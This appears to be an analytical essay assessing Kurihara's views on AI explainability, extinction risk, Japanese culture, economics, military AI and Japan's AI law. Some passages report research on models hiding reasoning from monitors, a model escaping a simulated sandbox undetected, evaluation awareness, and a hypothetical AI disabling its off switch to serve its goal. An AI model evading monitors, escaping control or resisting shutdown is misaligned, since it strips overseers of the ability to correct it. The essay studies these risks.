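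### Explanations and hidden reasoning

Kurihara's main safeguard is for AI to explain its decisions in terms people understand. Some people argue instead that AI must be transparent, meaning that its developers should show how the system produced a decision. Kurihara replies that nobody can follow the detailed workings of a network with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and that it would not help much if they could. To get understandable explanations, he looks to causal inference, which he illustrates with the Japanese proverb "when the wind blows, the bucket-makers profit". The AI should be able to trace the steps from the profit back to the wind. The proverb is an unfortunate choice, because Japanese speakers also use it to mock far-fetched reasoning, in which every step sounds possible but the conclusion is absurd.

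Recent research supports his view that full transparency is difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the Anthropic team studying the inner workings of AI models has moved away from its long-term aim of understanding them completely because this has proved difficult. The team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

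But Kurihara was too quick to dismiss looking inside a model, because partial inspection can be useful even if nobody ever understands the whole network. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Investigators also use the tools to find out why a model misbehaved.

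It is becoming more important because models write down less of their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. The Chinese news site ifeng gives details of the tests in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

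OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and concluded that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models get more intelligent. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often than earlier models.

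Watching what a model does is only a partial substitute. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from a weak simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach, while a monitor could see its actions but not its reasoning. ifeng reports that 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In 96% of runs in a separate pre-release test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes it harder to build trust from a record of good behaviour, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

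These experiments concern the reasoning a model writes while it works, whereas Kurihara wants an explanation for the people affected. He could fairly say that people judge a human expert's argument without examining the expert's brain. The villagers in the hospital example could check the costs and travel times an AI cited, and reject its advice if the figures were wrong. They would find it much harder to tell whether the AI had left out a reason, and a system exploiting them could explain itself just as clearly.

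## Existential risk and what Japan should do

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Kurihara was examining popular fears of AI well before ChatGPT, and his later warnings about control build on that work, though his essays don't make a full argument about existential risk.

### Fears from before ChatGPT

Kurihara spoke about "AI threat" theories to a study group on information law in November 2020, and his 2021 essay has the same title. He attributes part of the fear to the name "artificial intelligence". Engineers who build an artificial satellite know how a satellite works, but there is no agreed specification of intelligence, so people take their ideas of it from science-fiction films.

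Kurihara argues that people are responsible for some of the harms blamed on AI. He says people use AI to take jobs from others, and notes that nobody accuses calculators of stealing work. He also attributes bias to the people who write, collect and label the data. Each item may contain only a trace of bias, but training on huge amounts of data concentrates it until it affects the results. He doubts that anyone could remove bias completely, because people of different periods and countries disagree about what is neutral. This is a fair account of responsibility, but it offers little to someone who has lost a job or an applicant rejected by a biased system.

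Kurihara also finds it odd that people insist on being able to understand and control AI in particular. No engineer now understands all the code in a computer's operating system, and his 2020 slides cite the fault that halted all share trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange that October. He proposes having AI supervise AI, though someone would still have to check whether the supervising AI worked, and he admits that this approach leaves people less and less room to intervene.

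Other fears come from appearances. People see a mind in a Roomba or in Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and then worry that it might hurt them. In 2019, NHK's New Year's Eve song contest divided the public by featuring an AI recreation of Hibari Misora, a singer who died in 1989. Kurihara blames the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost human but not quite. He is sure that the synthetic voice would have caused no trouble if it had been played over old film of her. But some viewers may have objected because Misora never agreed to the performance, and a better picture would not have satisfied them. Kurihara touches on consent in the slides, where he suggests that people declare whether others may use their data.

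He takes machines acting in groups much more seriously. Suppose nearly every share-trading program sells heavily once prices fall past a certain point, and a few also sell when words such as "disaster" or "terror" flood Twitter. A burst of gloomy posts sets off those few, their sales push prices down, and the fall sets off all the others. The market crashes even though each program did what its makers intended. Such a crash is extremely hard to predict because the programs are fast and complex and each firm keeps its rules secret. Kurihara fears that the same thing could happen with armed drones, even when each works perfectly by itself. He cites a 2018 demonstration by a Chinese state company in which 119 drones gathered, scattered and surrounded a target.

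This is the best argument in the essay, and it does not depend on any machine being clever or hostile. If it is right, engineers cannot show that a group of systems is safe by testing each system separately. That limit matters more now that companies run AI agents in large groups.

Kurihara does not include human extinction among the fears he categorizes. He mentions only briefly that an autonomous AI must not rewrite its own purpose. In his 2020 slides, he also says that a machine that generates its own purposes leads towards superintelligence.

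### An AI that changes its purpose

In 2024, Kurihara warned that if AI rewrites its own purpose, people may lose control of it completely. He expects AI to surpass people in function, noting that it has no natural lifespan and can evolve far faster than living things. People will still design the first version, so he asks them to do it carefully.

However, Kurihara doubts that humanity can solve war and climate change unaided. He compares humanity to passengers panicking on a sinking boat. He argues that technology brought people to this point at their own request, so they must also use technology to save themselves, and he thinks AI offers a chance to do so.

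That conclusion doesn't follow. When a technology has done harm, the answer may be to use less of it or to govern it better. Countries already have many of the means to cut emissions, and they argue mostly about who should pay. AI tools that aren't autonomous could help by finding a cheaper battery material or a compromise that every government prefers. To justify the risks of autonomous AI, Kurihara has to show that such tools would not be enough. His main reason is that politicians hesitate to impose losses on individuals and an autonomous AI would not, but it is disputable whether that is an advantage.

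By May 2026, Kurihara sounded more alarmed, though more about society than about machines escaping control. He compared Japan to the mud boat in the folk tale *Kachi-kachi Yama*, which dissolves in the water with its passenger aboard. He said that false information and crowd behaviour online were dividing society and pushing democracy towards collapse.

### The Western argument

The best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Soares has also discussed it with Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* and in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), which covers whether anyone can predict systems that developers have "grown" rather than "crafted". The argument has roughly four premises.

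| Premise | Kurihara's position |
|---|---|
| Developers will build AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. | Accepts it, without giving a date. |
| Developers grow AI by training it, so they cannot choose exactly what it will pursue. | Leaves it alone. He generally assumes that designers set the purpose. |
| Almost any aim gives an AI reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering. | Leaves it alone. He fears a change of purpose instead. |
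| People would lose a conflict with such an AI, and with it their lives or their control over the future. | Accepts that people could lose control completely, but does not argue that they would die. |

Kurihara rejects none of these premises outright, but he does not share the book's conclusion that nobody should build such an AI. He differs from the book mainly on the second and third premises. He worries that an AI will abandon the purpose people gave it, while Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could be lethal without changing its aims.

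A very capable AI told to keep a family's house clean might work out that children bring in mud and that it cannot clean once switched off. Locking the children out and disabling the switch would both serve the purpose it was given, without the AI rewriting that purpose. Under Kurihara's own definition, choosing such sub-goals makes an AI autonomous. In published safety tests, AI agents pursuing goals set by people have also acted against their developers' wishes.

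Kurihara came closer to this problem in a lecture to a Japanese academic society for security and trade. In his slides, *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット* ("AI robots that cross the border between science fiction and reality"; Kurihara, 2025), he asks how people should set an AI's purpose in the first place. He also lists making that purpose unchangeable as a technical concern, but does not say who should be unable to change it. It is sensible to stop the AI from changing its own purpose, but if the designers can't change it either, any mistake in their first design becomes permanent. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI would tend to protect its purpose anyway, because a version of itself with different aims would do less to achieve the present ones. If he is right, building an AI that lets people correct it is harder than building one that keeps its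 purpose.

The Western argument also has a gap. Imprecise training may give an AI different aims from the ones its developers wanted, but the difference need not be deadly. Developers may also notice and fix mistakes while their systems are still weak. The book's title is right only if those fixes fail once AI becomes much more capable, which is possible but does not follow from the four premises.

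These ideas reached a wide audience in 2023. In an open letter on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers.

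Kurihara's view of these appeals is unknown. His 2024 essay does not mention them or Hinton. He may have discussed the pause during his appearance on *Hodo 1930*, which his research centre dates to 18 April 2023, or in the third *IT Hihyo* interview, but no text of either was available to check. JSAI issued a message on large generative models on 25 April 2023, but he did not become its president until more than a year later, so the message is not evidence of his own opinion.

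Another Japanese learned society, the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers, did take a position on stopping research. In June 2023, its president, Katsuhiko Kawazoe, called it undesirable to halt work on generative AI "unthinkingly" and wanted research to continue in line with social consensus and with an eye to its consequences. More than 1,000 experts and public figures, including Hinton, have since called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Kurihara asks designers to be careful but sets no conditions for continuing their work.

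### Astro Boy and the Christian world

In the interview with FRIDAY DIGITAL, Kurihara gives a cultural reason for Japan to go ahead with autonomous AI. He says that in the Christian world, humans stand beneath God and technology exists to help humans, so a robot is only a tool and people resist AI that acts on its own initiative. He connects this with the growing movement to regulate autonomous robots, especially in the European Union. The Japanese, he says, grew up with Astro Boy and the robot cat Doraemon as friends, and live happily among the mascots that promote towns and companies. He therefore expects Japan to become the site of a grand experiment with autonomous robots.

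Surveys give little support to the stereotype that Japanese people are especially positive about robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries on negative attitudes to robots. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), by Karl MacDorman and colleagues, compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but the two groups had similar results on tests of automatic associations, linking humans with pleasant things and robots with weapons. These studies are better evidence of public attitudes than a list of cartoon characters, but neither sample represents a whole country, since the first drew heavily on Aibo enthusiasts and the second on academics. Both studies also predate conversational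 AI.

Kurihara's own writing also counts against the theory. The Misora broadcast upset many people in Japan, but he felt no unease about an American museum's AI recreation of Salvador Dalí. He attributed the difference to image quality and did not mention religion. In 2024, he wrote that Japan used generative AI less than other countries did. He could blame poor digital skills, but that would still mean cultural acceptance has not been enough to get people to use even the tools. American companies, working in a largely Christian country, have built many of the leading AI agents.

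Jiro Kokuryo, another Keio professor, draws a milder version of the contrast. Kokuryo led a research programme organised around *najimi*, a Japanese word for growing familiar with something, which treats people and machines as partners that evolve together. Kokuryo writes that Western discussion tends to focus on whether AI will steal jobs, while *najimi* directs attention to how machines change the division of labour in a community. The second question is useful, but the contrast with the West is weak, since Kurihara also warns the Japanese public that AI will take their jobs.

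In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2017), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues that the Japanese state and industry have promoted household robots partly to preserve a conventional idea of the family and to avoid relying on immigrant carers. Kurihara's centre likewise presents AI as labour for a country with very few children. A shortage of carers is a stronger reason to test robots in Japan than affection for Astro Boy, and testers can measure results such as whether care home residents fall less often.

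The stories are also less comforting than Kurihara implies. Astro Boy's creator rejects him and sells him to a circus, and humans in the series often treat robots as inferiors. Doraemon keeps lending gadgets to Nobita, a lazy schoolboy who relies on them to escape his problems and usually makes things worse. Kurihara says that the Japanese will have to decide "what to do with Doraemon", and the manga already illustrates his fear of AI dependence well.

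### Invention, skills and omotenashi

Kurihara bases his economic advice on Japan's scarce natural resources and declining productive power. In 2024, he said that producing a lot of innovation was the only way out. In May 2026, he said emphatically that generative AI would help the economy, but added that the way it was being used would give only a short-term lift. Companies use it to save time on summaries, reports and emails. Those gains stop once they have saved all the time they can, whereas inventions can lead to further inventions.

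Simple arithmetic supports part of this. If staff spend a tenth of their hours on minutes and reports, and AI halves that, they can do about 6% more of everything else. Even if AI did all of the paperwork, the gain would be about 11%, and it would come only once. The growth would be "short-term", but output would stay higher afterward. A country with a shrinking workforce has good reason to want that, even if no invention follows.

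Kurihara argues that Japan digitised slowly because its workers did their jobs well without digital technology, so they had little reason to change and their digital skills stayed low. He says people who cannot use current technology will not even work efficiently, let alone invent anything. This conflicts with his dislike of too much computer teaching in primary schools, unless the training goes mainly to older pupils and adults. In February 2025, the Science Council of Japan similarly called for support for retraining and for closing regional gaps in skills.

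He also wants Japan to build AI capable of *omotenashi*, or anticipatory hospitality. A chatbot gives unexpected ideas only to users who prompt it well. An *omotenashi* AI would detect what someone was working on and offer an idea at the right moment, so less skilled users could benefit too.

The 2021 essay describes a forerunner called ambient computing, in which the system, not the user, starts each service, so it must constantly watch people and predict what they will do. Kurihara expected people to mistakenly believe their own abilities had improved, because they would not see the help they were getting. He presented this as a stage on the way to AI that actually improves people's abilities, but it also describes how someone could become dependent without noticing. An *omotenashi* AI would need to make its help visible and sometimes withhold it, as a good teacher does. It would also collect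 a detailed record of each user's life, and Kurihara says little about who would keep that record.

Japan's advantage here is doubtful. In 2021, Kurihara thought the country had fallen far behind the United States and China in machine learning but not in autonomy, which he considered a different technology. The two are now much less separate, because developers build autonomous agents on LLMs. A Japanese company could still do well by fitting LLMs into care robots or factory machines, but it would probably depend on foreign models or on domestic ones that lag behind them.

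### If the other side uses AI

In his 2025 lecture, Kurihara applies similar reasoning to defence. He says that dialogue would be the ideal way to settle conflicts, but that other countries will use AI, so Japan will have no choice but to use it too. He argues that armed forces should use AI for sensing because it already recognises things faster and more accurately than people. He says they should generally use it for judgement as well, even though it tends to invent facts and is vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions.

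Kurihara then argues that if an enemy lets AI make its decisions, a defender has only an instant to respond, and people are slower and make more mistakes. Strict rules would make the defender's AI less adaptable, and the more adaptable side would win. Each side would therefore hand everything to AI, including the decision to fire, and people would give only broad orders. Kurihara puts this last step under the heading "if results are everything", so it may be a warning more than a recommendation. In 2021, he called it outrageous for a machine to take a human life.

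It would fail as a recommendation. Others will use AI, so there is good reason to have defences against it, and speed clearly matters when a missile is minutes away. But choosing which people to kill rarely has to happen in an instant. Lavender's reported errors came from too little checking, which a faster system would not have corrected.

By this argument, each side may be safer if it delegates more to machines than its rival does, yet both are in greater danger once neither can stop them. Kurihara's example of the flash crash shows why. After the American crash of May 2010, regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares. An exchange can impose such a pause on every trader at once, but no one can impose one on two armies. Countries would have to agree on limits before a war, and the agreement would have to solve the problem that "others will use it". Kurihara does list unexpected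 group behaviour among his technical concerns, along with what an AI might learn to do in order to win. He ends by asking how academics should design research that has both civilian and military uses, and says they need to talk to the people involved.

### Japan's law and policy

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 matches Kurihara's economic advice more closely than his warnings. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national AI plan. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but the Act imposes no fines and does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. The cabinet adopted the plan in December 2025, aiming to speed up the use of AI, strengthen domestic development, and give Japan a leading role in AI governance.

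The Science Council of Japan shares Kurihara's hope that generative AI could help solve humanity's major problems, but its advice about institutions is more concrete. It wants companies to disclose enough good information, developers to be more open about how they build their systems, and the authorities to be able to respond quickly in a crisis. Kurihara's essays contain almost no advice of this kind. He asks for care in the initial design but doesn't say who would inspect it.

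Disclosure would help, because outsiders cannot judge a design they know nothing about. An inspector would also need the power to delay a release, a power the Act does not provide. If the most capable autonomous AI comes from the United States or China, its first design will be finished before it reaches Japan, so acting on Kurihara's caution would depend on agreements with those countries as much as on Japanese law.
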